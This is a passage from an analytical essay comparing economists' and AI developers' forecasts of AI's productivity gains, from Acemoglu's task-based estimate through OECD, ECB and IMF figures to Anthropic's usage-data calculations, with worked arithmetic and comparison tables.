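0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is thus 0.66 percent higher after ten years, so its annual growth is about 0.07 percentage points higher. Acemoglu treats a productivity gain as equal to a cost saving, which slightly inflates the result. For example, a call center worker who handles 14 percent more customers an hour costs only about 12 percent less per customer.

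The April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent, and people still cite both figures. They differ because the draft used a different labor share, 57 percent, which gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071.

Acemoglu also tried a higher estimate of the saving by including a third trial, by Peng and co-authors, in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. This raises the average saving to about 37 percent and the ten-year gain to about 0.9 percent. He found that allowing for cheaper computer chips had an effect of similar size.

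He then lowered the estimate, because the trials had covered work that is easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success, as when a piece of code passes or fails a test. Hard tasks depend on context and have no such measure, as when a manager decides whether to close a branch. AI has to learn these mostly from records of what people did, whether or not they were right. Acemoglu classed at most 73 percent of exposed tasks as easy and assumed that savings on the rest would be about a quarter as large:

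0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53

He called these assumptions speculative, but they matter little to the dispute over his forecast, because the estimate would only return to 0.66 percent if every exposed task were easy.

GDP rises more than TFP because firms respond by adding capital. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, the gain could reach 1.4 to 1.56 percent. With the reduction for hard tasks, the GDP gain is at most 0.90 percent. He considers TFP the better guide to welfare because people have to consume less to fund the extra capital.

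### Aghion and Bunel's higher estimates

Two months after Acemoglu's draft, Philippe Aghion, one of the growth theorists who had modeled automated research, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France put different inputs into the same formula. In *AI and Growth* (2024), they estimated that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year by the formula and 0.8 to 1.3 points by comparison with earlier technologies.

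The historical estimate is based on how much productivity growth rose when earlier technologies spread. European labor productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, as electricity spread, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. American productivity growth rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as firms adopted computers and the internet, an increase of 0.8 points. Growth later fell back in both cases, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to be temporary too.

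This method attributes the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods to electricity and computers. It also requires a starting date for AI. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel counted thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so AI's gains would begin in the mid-2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put their start in the 2050s.

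For the formula, they first set a range for each input. They took the exposed share to be between 18.5 and 68 percent, the profitable share between 23 and 80 percent, and the labor saving between 27 and 40 percent. They kept the labor share of 57 percent from Acemoglu's draft. Using all the lowest values gives 0.07 points a year, and using all the highest gives 1.24. Their main estimate is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

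Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. They call it a median, but they calculated it from one set of chosen inputs rather than taking the middle of a distribution.

The formula estimates TFP, while the historical comparison uses labor productivity. Dividing the formula's 0.68 by a labor share of 0.6 converts it to labor productivity and gives 1.1 points a year, which is inside the historical range. The two methods therefore agree better than the published figures suggest, but both leave enough to the user's judgment that their agreement isn't strong evidence. *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later opinion article by Aghion and Bunel, repeated the range of 0.8 to 1.3.

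### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, has an online calculator called *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026. It compares the two papers' inputs. For each input, the last column of the table shows what Acemoglu's ten-year gain would be if he changed only that input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this change |
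|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Profitable share of exposed work | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| All four | | | about 10 | 6.8% |

The gap between the forecasts comes from moderate differences in all four inputs, whose ratios multiply to about ten. Tripling the exposed share alone would raise the gain to only 2 percent over ten years.

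Exposure makes the largest difference and is the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's inputs. Their 60 percent figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and co-authors, who rated occupations by the abilities they require. That approach counts whole jobs as exposed, including tasks within them that AI can't do. Using 20 percent instead, with the other inputs unchanged, would reduce Aghion and Bunel's estimate to 0.23 points a year, still more than three times Acemoglu's.

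Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent reflects what AI cost when Svanberg and co-authors did their study, so applying it to a decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. In the same study, the profitable share rises to about 50 percent within ten years if costs fall 22 percent a year, the recent rate of decline in the cost of computing, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. Some costs, such as the staff time needed to adapt a system to a firm, may fall more slowly, but the share is unlikely to stay at 23 percent. If it were 50 percent and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's estimated gain would more than double, to 1.4 percent.

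The estimates of savings differ because they use different results. Acemoglu left out the programming trial because its task was so narrow, and he used the call center's early gain of 14 percent. Aghion and Bunel included the programming trial and used the call center's gain after a few months, which was 25 percent. Their three figures of 25, 40 and 56 percent average about 40 percent.

### When savings are large

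Hulten's theorem is an approximation, so the low forecast could in principle come from the method and not the inputs. To test this, let c be the fraction of the old cost that remains and e the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The exact result, if labor and capital can move freely between tasks, is:

new output / old output = (1 − s + s × c^(1−e))^(−1/(1−e))

When c is zero, this becomes the growth models' formula for tasks that machines do for free. The table compares it with the approximation.

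| Affected share of economy | Cost saving | Share × saving | Exact gain, elasticity 0.5 | Exact gain, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.69% | 0.77% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 58% | 270% |

For Acemoglu's inputs, the approximation is off by at most about a tenth of a percentage point over ten years, but for large savings it fails badly. A saving can't exceed 100 percent, so multiplying it by the affected share can never give a gain larger than that share, even if the work becomes free. Yet a 90 percent saving lets the same money buy ten times as much of that work.

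Spending also shifts as the affected tasks get cheaper, which a forecast leaves out if it holds their share of spending at 30 percent. In the last row, that share falls to 12 percent if tasks are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), so each further saving has a smaller overall effect. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), people buy so much more of the cheap output that its share rises to 81 percent, and each further saving has a larger effect.

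Korinek and colleagues reduce the first problem by measuring savings in logarithms, so halving a cost twice counts twice as much as halving it once. According to the MIT Stone Center, the simple product gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent by 2030 in their scenario of extreme change, and their full model gives 13.4 percent. The simple product slightly overstates the gain, as expected with their elasticity of 0.5. Their scenario of modest change has inputs close to Acemoglu's and a similar gain of 0.7 percent, but over six years instead of ten.

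The approximation therefore doesn't explain why Acemoglu's forecast is so low. It would become a serious problem only if AI made a large part of the economy's work very cheap.

### What the formula leaves out

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the method itself. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post that shares the paper's title, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he wrote that a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible. That is almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's figure and ten times the draft's estimate.

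Cowen's main complaint is that Acemoglu leaves out new products. The formula multiplies a product's share of past spending by the cost saving, so the result is zero for a product that nobody could buy before. Cowen's example is Character.ai, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Such a product is worth more when older products are poor substitutes for it.

Acemoglu left this out deliberately. He distinguishes four ways for AI to raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping people with tasks they still do, improving work that machines already do, and making new tasks possible. His estimate covers only the first two. He argued that new tasks are harder to measure, and the exposure ratings don't include them. He also thought the industry was focusing on automation and advertising, and that better results might need new institutions and regulations. In MIT's *What do we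 know about the economics of AI?*, he says better uses of generative AI could raise productivity more, but companies are not prioritizing them.

Acemoglu's own account of economic history makes it hard to defend a figure of zero for new tasks. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he tells Cowen that new tasks account for about 40 to 50 percent of the work people do in the United States today. Cowen replies that new tasks often come from the machines themselves, and Acemoglu agrees. But he insists that companies can choose whether to create them. He says Japanese and South Korean carmakers created many new tasks when they brought in robots, while American carmakers did not. The estimate of 0.66 percent is best understood as the gain from doing existing work more cheaply, and it covers AI's whole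 effect only if companies create almost no valuable new work with AI.

Acemoglu also calculated how much harm new products could do. He drew on a study of social media in which each $53 of monthly revenue per user came with $19 of harm, because people felt they had to use the services when others did but would have preferred that nobody used them. If AI added 2 percent to GDP entirely through such products, welfare would fall by 2 × 19/53, or 0.72 percent. Cowen doubts the comparison, since many people use AI simply because they enjoy it. Acemoglu called the calculation very speculative.

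Cowen also expects AI to drive the least productive firms out of business, as international trade does. This challenges the assumption in Hulten's theorem that workers and machines are already where they produce the most. If poorly run firms employ good workers, the economy gains when those workers move to better firms, on top of any cost saving. Cowen doesn't estimate the size of this gain.

Acemoglu also left out scientific progress, because he thought large advances were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Cowen calls this misleading if big gains arrive in years 10 to 15, and asks whether better software engineering counts as new science. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, faster research has only a small effect by 2030, which supports Acemoglu on timing, but even half a percent would be large compared with his total of 0.66 percent.

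Aghion and Bunel leave out the automation of research too, and in that respect regard their estimate as a lower bound. But they also see a risk that weak competition could hold growth below their estimate, because a few large firms control much of the data and computing power that AI developers need and could keep new companies out.

### Acemoglu's position on agents

Acemoglu kept his forecast after AI agents came into wide use. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his June 2026 estimate as a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, the same as the 2024 draft's figure after the reduction for hard tasks. The estimate still assumes that firms can profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks.

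MIT News reports that he told The Washington Post he had seen "an acceleration" in progress around the start of 2026, and that agents were "certainly much better" at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. But he does not expect widespread automation within the next few years, as Hemmadi (2026) reported from a talk in Toronto in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*. The MIT Stone Center also quotes him calling it "a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people.

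Acemoglu's reasons concern reliability and how long it takes to turn a capability into a useful product. In a July 2026 essay, republished in translation by the Chinese business site Huxiu, he recalls that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

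The 5 percent also has a different meaning in the essay. The paper's 4.6 percent was the share of tasks that AI would take over or help with, while the essay's figure of less than 5 percent is the share of work that AI could replace completely within ten years. If Acemoglu still expects AI to help with other work, that help should be added to the 5 percent, and his forecast should be higher.

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI," meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. But his own formula gives a substantial gain with less capable AI. If agents did the same 4.6 percent of tasks outright and saved 90 percent of the labor cost, TFP would rise by 0.046 × 0.9 × 0.535, or 2.2 percent, over ten years. If they could do all the work that GPT-4 rated as exposed in 2023 at the same saving, the gain would be 9.6 percent,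 or about 0.9 percentage points a year. That would require reliable and affordable agents for only a fifth of today's work.

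## Lowered expectations in 2024 and 2025

Most of the lower forecasts of 2024 and 2025 came from new authors, such as Acemoglu, rather than from forecasters revising their own estimates. A forecaster may also expect the same gain to arrive later, which lowers the yearly boost. Goldman Sachs still expected the gain it had forecast and mainly added dates for it. The clearest revision of the period was upward.

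### Goldman Sachs after 2023

Goldman Sachs changed its tone in June 2024 with the report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, estimated that building the infrastructure for AI would cost more than $1 trillion over several years, and doubted that AI could solve problems valuable enough to justify the expense. He also expected firms to lose any savings from AI to competition, which would hurt shareholders but not necessarily growth. If every insurer handles claims in fewer hours and cuts its premiums, profits stay the same while output per hour rises.

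In the same report Joseph Briggs, an economist who had worked on the 2023 estimate, left it unchanged. He still thought AI could raise American labor productivity by as much as 15 percent once firms had widely adopted it, or about 1.5 points a year for ten years. But he expected AI to have raised GDP by only 6.1 percent by 2034, because too few firms were using it for large effects in the next few years. The original estimate had already assumed a delay, since its ten-year boost began only when about half of businesses had adopted AI. The bank added dates when it built this timing into its growth forecasts in the autumn of 2023, well before Covello's criticism.

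The 6.1 percent averages about 0.6 percentage points a year, more than the 0.4 points by which the bank had raised its growth forecast for 2034. The forecast rose by less because the bank also assumed that firms would divert some investment from other technologies to AI, and that productivity without AI would have grown more slowly than the bank had previously thought.

Briggs also explained why his estimate of the TFP gain, 9.2 percent, was so far above Acemoglu's 0.53 percent. About half of the gap, 4.3 points, came from Acemoglu's assumption that AI would pay for itself in only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Another 2.4 points came from displaced workers moving to new jobs and from new kinds of work, which Acemoglu left out. Briggs accepted that automating many exposed tasks did not yet pay and might not within ten years, but he expected costs to fall eventually, as they usually do with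 new technologies. The largest part of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The comparison exaggerates the gap over ten years, because Briggs's 9.2 percent is the gain after full adoption, which the bank did not expect by 2034.

### New authors, same formula

The other low figures came from economists who put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate, the labor savings on them, and labor's share of costs.

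Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, applied Acemoglu's method to 31 European countries. With his inputs, Europe's productivity gain was almost 0.8 percent. They then combined different measures of exposure and adoption into 44 scenarios. In their preferred scenario, using AI is profitable for an average of 18 percent of exposed tasks, a smaller share than in the United States because European wages are lower and AI therefore saves less money. This scenario also uses a broader measure of exposure, which more than offsets the lower share and raises the gain to 1.1 percent.

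Misch and co-authors describe their estimate as almost 60 percent above Acemoglu's American figure, but they expect the gain within five years and he allowed ten. Their estimate is about 0.22 percentage points per year, roughly three times his 0.07. The formula does not determine the period. They chose five years because they held AI's abilities and the profitable share constant, and thought both would probably change over a decade.

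The estimated gains varied widely by country and scenario. Luxembourg, with its banks and high wages, gained about 2 percent in the preferred scenario, more than four times Romania's gain. Norway's gain ranged from near zero to 5.1 percent depending on the scenario. The paper's widely noticed estimate that regulation could cut Europe's gain by over 30 percent assumes that licensing rules, privacy law and the EU's AI Act halve exposure to AI wherever they apply.

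Other IMF economists had estimated in 2024 that AI might add up to 0.8 points a year to growth. They covered a different region and used a different method, so the 1.1 percent was not a cut to their estimate. *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 1.1 percent in November.

The figure of 2.9 percent over ten years that people associate with the European Central Bank (ECB) is likewise not an official forecast. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, a paper for the bank's annual conference, calculated it for the euro area:

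0.43 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.029

Other plausible inputs gave 1.3 to 4.5 percent. Bergeaud counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above average on an index of how well AI's applications match the abilities the job needs. A large share of occupations will score above average however capable AI is, so the 43 percent is a weak guide to what AI can do.

In March 2025, *AI can boost productivity* (Bergeaud, González-Torres Fernández and colleagues, 2025), a post on the ECB's blog, again gave a figure of 2.9 percent. It started from a gain of 3.5 percent, higher than the earlier starting figure, and lowered it to allow for how ready each country was to use AI.

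A year later the ECB's chief economist presented new staff scenarios in *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026). In them, AI adds about 0.2 points a year to TFP if it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies and 0.3 to 0.4 if it spreads fast. The slow scenario assumes that 40 percent of employees use AI after ten years, but the bank's own survey found that 40 percent of euro area workers already did in 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. The slow scenario is still plausible only if heavy use is what matters, since just 7 percent of firms reported it. Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) described the most favorable scenario as a rise of more than 4 points in productivity growth, but that figure is a ten-year total, so annual growth would be only about 0.4 points higher.

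The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 1.5 percent by 2035 uses an exposed share of 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's, although both come from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Arnon gives two main reasons for the difference. Acemoglu left out tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. The original study scored these tasks 0.5, which he took to mean that AI could do exactly half of each, below his cutoff. He also weighted tasks of which AI could do 90 to 99 percent at 0.75, while Arnon weighted them at 0.95.

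Arnon started with Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks worth automating and assumed a labor saving of 25 percent. With a labor share of 0.535, these inputs give a long-run gain of only 1.2 percent. The forecast rises to roughly 3 percent because Arnon assumed that, over the coming decades, the affected share of GDP would grow from just under 10 to about 15 percent and the labor saving would grow to 40 percent. The timing of the gains depends on adoption. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.2 at the peak in 2032, so the low figure for 2035 partly reflects how late the gains arrive.

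| Estimate | Exposed share | Share of it where AI pays | Labor saving | TFP gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Arnon, United States | 40% | 23%, rising | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | about 40% (implied) | 18% | 27% | 1.1% in 5 years | 0.22 |
| Bergeaud, euro area | 43% | 40% | 35% | 2.9% in 10 years | 0.29 |

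Per year, all three later estimates are two to four times Acemoglu's, mainly because they are based on AI being able to help with about twice as much work. They count as lowered expectations only because they are below the figures from 2023.

### The OECD's two ranges

Largely the same economists published the OECD's estimates in late 2024 and June 2025. The top of their range for AI's contribution to labor productivity growth rose from 0.9 percentage points a year to 1.3, while the bottom stayed at 0.4. The 1.3 figure is for the United States and Britain.

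None of the increase comes from adding countries. *Miracle or Myth* already gave a range for the United States, and most of the countries added in 2025 gain less. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points for Italy and Japan in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. The industries whose work is most exposed to AI are finance, telecommunications, publishing, computing and professional services. They produce about a quarter of American output but only around 15 percent of Japan's or Italy's.

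Most of the increase comes from assuming that firms adopt AI faster. The 2025 paper considers three adoption paths, modeled on electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (rapid). Depending on the path, between 30 and about 60 percent of American firms use AI in their core business by 2034. The top figure of 1.3 points assumes rapid adoption and AI built into other software. With the same AI but medium adoption, the countries that benefit most gain about 1 point. This scenario is the closest match to the earlier paper's upper end of 0.9, which also assumed expanded abilities and relatively high adoption.

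About 0.3 of the 0.4 points added to the top of the range come from the new rapid path, and at most 0.1 is a revision. That 0.1 may be due to rounding or to the new adoption data, which Filippucci and colleagues made comparable across countries by counting only regular use in core business functions.

An updated version of *Miracle or Myth* later made a clearer revision. Its abstract, as quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?* ("Miracle or legend?"), says AI adds 0.3 to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, compared with 0.25 to 0.6 in the first version. Both ranges use the same unit and period, and the upper end rose by half. The increase is easy to miss because 0.9 was also the top of the original range for labor productivity. Converted at the first version's ratio, the new TFP range is about 0.45 to 1.35 points of labor productivity, so the authors may have carried over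 their assumptions from June.

### Danish workers and experienced programmers

Two studies from 2025 did much to lower expectations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users said that AI saved them about 3 percent of their working time.

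This conflicts less with the early trials than it seems to, because they measured time saved on tasks for which people used AI, while the 3 percent is a share of all working time. If AI saves a quarter of the time on a task, a worker who uses it for tasks that normally take about 12 percent of the week saves 3 percent overall. Unchanged pay and hours also don't rule out a productivity gain, since employees may produce more in the same hours for the same salary. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI had not yet changed the labor market than that it had not changed output.

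The other study was a randomized trial by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had done so by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when allowed to use it.

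The result applies to a small group of experts who used the tools of early 2025 and had little to gain from an assistant. Their error in estimating the effect on their own work may matter more for forecasting, because surveys such as the Danish one depend on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. It decided to change the trial's design.

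A single trial like this could change a forecast considerably. If Acemoglu had averaged the first METR result with the two trials he used, of writing and call center work, his forecast ten-year gain would have dropped from 0.66 to about 0.3 percent. With the later result for the same programmers, it would have been about 0.6 percent.

But the forecasters did not use these findings. Arnon's list of seven studies, published two months after the first METR trial, includes neither that trial nor the Danish study. It does include a study in which AI help with résumés made applicants 8 percent more likely to be hired, which is not a cost saving. In March 2026 the ECB's staff assumed a gain of 40 percent on exposed tasks, more than Bergeaud had in 2024. The OECD, Penn Wharton and the ECB did, however, base the pace of adoption in their forecasts on surveys of how many people and firms use AI.

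Coverage could be more pessimistic than the estimates it reported. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from February 2026, cited a survey in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. Yet it also roughly estimated that AI had contributed 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the previous year. The share of American working hours in which people used generative AI had risen by 1.6 points, from 4.1 to 5.7 percent, and multiplying that increase by a gain of 15 to 30 percent gives about that range. The Economist called the estimate almost certainly too high because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. But even a tenth of it would exceed the 0.01 points that Arnon had estimated for 2025.

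## Forecasts by AI developers from their own usage data

Exposure ratings are judgments about what AI could do, and surveys of adoption rely on what people report about themselves. AI developers also have records of what people ask their models to do. If lawyers regularly have Anthropic's Claude draft contracts, a forecaster doesn't need a rater to decide whether AI can help with contracts. A task that AI could do but nobody gives it, such as the online merchant's confirmation e-mail, doesn't appear in the records. But each developer's records cover only its own customers, and a task may be missing either because AI can't do it or because nobody has tried.

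### From 100,000 conversations to 1.8 points a year

In its November 2025 study, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service. It had Claude estimate how long the work in each conversation would take a competent professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. On average, Claude estimated that the work would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using Claude reduced that time by about 80 percent.

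The researchers then matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET and took the median estimate for each task. The average task would have cost $55 in labor at the wages of the matching occupations. The savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

To add up the tasks, the researchers needed to know how much of the country's work each one represents. Claude estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time, and official statistics gave each occupation's share of all wages. By Hulten's theorem, each task then contributes:

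occupation's share of wages × task's share of the occupation's time × log gain

The log gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the time a task takes without AI to the time it takes with AI. If AI saves 80 percent of the time, the log gain is ln(5), or about 1.6. The log gain is set to zero for tasks missing from the sample.

Take programmers. Claude estimated that they spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 percent analyzing and rewriting programs. If AI saves the average 80 percent on both and nothing on the rest of the job, the occupation's log gain is:

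(0.23 + 0.15) × 1.6 = 0.61

That means 84 percent more output per hour. If programmers earned 1 percent of all American wages, this gain would raise national labor productivity by about 0.6 percent in total, or 0.06 percentage points a year for ten years.

Across all occupations, the gains come to about 18 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year and 1.1 points of TFP growth. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain, about 0.34 points a year. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appeared in the sample.

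Acemoglu used the same theorem, but Anthropic's estimate of the ten-year TFP gain is about 16 times his. The 18 percent total implies that the sampled tasks make up about 11 percent of paid work (0.18 / 1.6), while Acemoglu expected firms to use AI for 4.6 percent. Most of the difference comes from the saving per task, which Anthropic puts at 1.6, about six times Acemoglu's 0.27.

Assuming universal adoption within ten years raises the estimate, and so does assuming that AI saves as much time on every instance of a task as on those in the sample. Holding AI models and people's skill in using them at their late 2025 level lowers it, as does leaving out the possibility that AI speeds up research. Anthropic thought its figure might be a rough lower bound as models improved, although uneven adoption could reduce the gains in the short term.

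### The correction for failed tasks

The November calculation did not account for the possibility that Claude might fail. In January, Anthropic (2026) corrected for this in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The new sample had a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, which lets firms build Claude into their own software. Claude rated its own work as successful in 67 percent of the conversations and 49 percent of the API records.

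The researchers multiplied each task's log gain by its success rate. Claude estimated a 61 percent success rate for software development. In the programmer example, that rate would lower the log gain from 0.61 to 0.37 and the extra output per hour from 84 to 45 percent. The researchers also tested a case in which tasks within a job were poor substitutes for one another, so that the slow ones became bottlenecks.

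| Adjustment | Claude.ai, points a year | API, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The title of The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* is accurate only for the estimate from API data, because the estimate from chat data fell by a third. If tasks were good substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 1.5, the productivity boost before correcting for failures would be 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

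The bottleneck adjustment may be too severe. In the programmer example, it lowers the extra output from 84 to 44 percent:

1 / (0.62 + 0.38/5) = 1.44

This formula assumes that programmers divide their hours between tasks as before. If they could move the saved hours to the slower tasks, the same elasticity would give about 60 percent.

The correction for failures, in contrast, may be too mild. Suppose a user spends 18 minutes on a 90-minute task with Claude, but Claude fails a third of the time and the user then has to do the whole task by hand. The average time is 48 minutes, a log gain of 0.63. Anthropic's method multiplies the log gain from a success, 1.6, by the success rate, which gives 1.07. Using 0.63 instead would lower the chat-based estimate from 1.2 to about 0.7 points a year. Anthropic's method makes more sense if a task has many parts and workers use AI only for the parts it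 does well.

A larger uncertainty comes from the threshold for counting a task, which is described in a footnote to the January report. The researchers counted a task only if it appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. They chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year, so the agreement between the two samples is not independent confirmation. With a threshold of 15 appearances, the estimate rises to about 5 points a year. The calculation assumes that everyone who does a counted task will eventually use AI for it, however rarely the task appeared. Because a larger sample includes more rare tasks, the forecast rises with sample size unless the threshold is also raised.

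### Claude as the judge of its own work

Claude supplied both time estimates, as well as the division of the working week and the success rates. When Anthropic reworded the question to test the reliability of Claude's time estimates, the answers changed little (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93), but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

A second test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 tasks in open-source software projects. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the programmers' own estimates did, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.50. They were worse at predicting the actual times, explaining about a fifth of the variation on a logarithmic scale, while the programmers' estimates explained nearly half.

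Neither test checks the average ratio of time without AI to time with it, which matters most for the growth forecast. If Claude had estimated every unaided time at twice its true length, the correlations would be the same, but correcting the error would lower the log gain from 1.6 to 0.9 and the forecast from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year. Anthropic found that Claude tends to overestimate, and acknowledged that it had no real-world data to validate the time savings.

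Time spent checking Claude's work could lower the forecast just as much. Claude's instructions were to include time spent reviewing its output and, where directly relevant, running code elsewhere. But the conversations didn't show what users did afterward, so Claude's estimates of that time were guesses. If the user in the 90-minute example spends another 18 minutes correcting the result, the saving falls from 80 to 60 percent, which again lowers the forecast to about 1.0 points.

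The work of checking AI output may grow as people delegate more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Their output still rose as they adopted AI, so the need for checking reduced the gain but did not eliminate it.

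The sample is also selective, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Weighting occupations by wages keeps programmers from dominating the result because they use Claude heavily, but it doesn't correct for which tasks people choose within an occupation. Lawyers, for example, may give Claude easier contracts than the ones they draft themselves. The January report also classed only 46 percent of Claude.ai conversations as work. Its category for educational tasks included students' coursework, so a student's homework question can count toward the time AI would save a teacher.

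### The smaller gain in Anthropic's 2026 scenarios

Korinek and colleagues used much smaller gains per task in their September 2026 scenarios, although one of them, Peter McCrory, had co-written the conversation study. Their starting values are 0.30 to 0.45 in logs, about a quarter of the earlier figure of 1.6.

| Log gain | Time saved | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 26 percent | 35 percent |
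| 0.45 | 36 percent | 57 percent |
| 1.6 | 80 percent | about 400 percent |

They took these values, which they describe as "all-in" gains, from field trials and from firms at the forefront of AI use. A trial in a call center, for example, measures how many customers an employee helps in an hour, so the result reflects bad suggestions, time spent checking, and calls in which AI did not help. A transcript shows only the part of the work that went through Claude. With gains of 0.30 to 0.45, the November calculation would give 0.3 to 0.5 points a year instead of 1.8. Even in the fastest scenario, the gain per task reaches only 0.80 by 2030.

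Korinek and colleagues did use Claude's records to estimate which work AI affects. Their starting figure is 14 percent of the economy's tasks, counting those where Claude only assists at half weight. The records can't show how often people do the same tasks without AI, so for adoption they turned to the Census Bureau. Its surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms used it for few tasks and only some of the time. The scenarios therefore start with AI doing 10 percent of the work it affects. With labor's share at 0.6, the TFP gain by mid-2026 is:

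0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.3 to 0.4 percent in total

With full adoption and a log gain of 1.6, the same 14 percent of tasks would give a total gain of about 13 percent, close to the conversation study's ten-year total of 11 percent. The two approaches therefore give roughly similar estimates of how much work AI can help with, but different estimates of how much it saves and how soon people will use it.

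### Usage data after chat

The Economic Index report of March 2026 found that people were using Claude.ai for a wider range of tasks. PPC Land reports that the average wage in occupations matching those tasks fell from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, still above the American average of $37.30. According to Anthropic (2026), experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. If people learn to use AI better, the November study's assumption that their skill stays constant was too cautious. But experienced users may have done better because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

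By June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, because more of them were giving long tasks to agents. The median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a single human prompt. With so few prompts, it is hard to tell from the transcript how long the user spent planning or checking the work.

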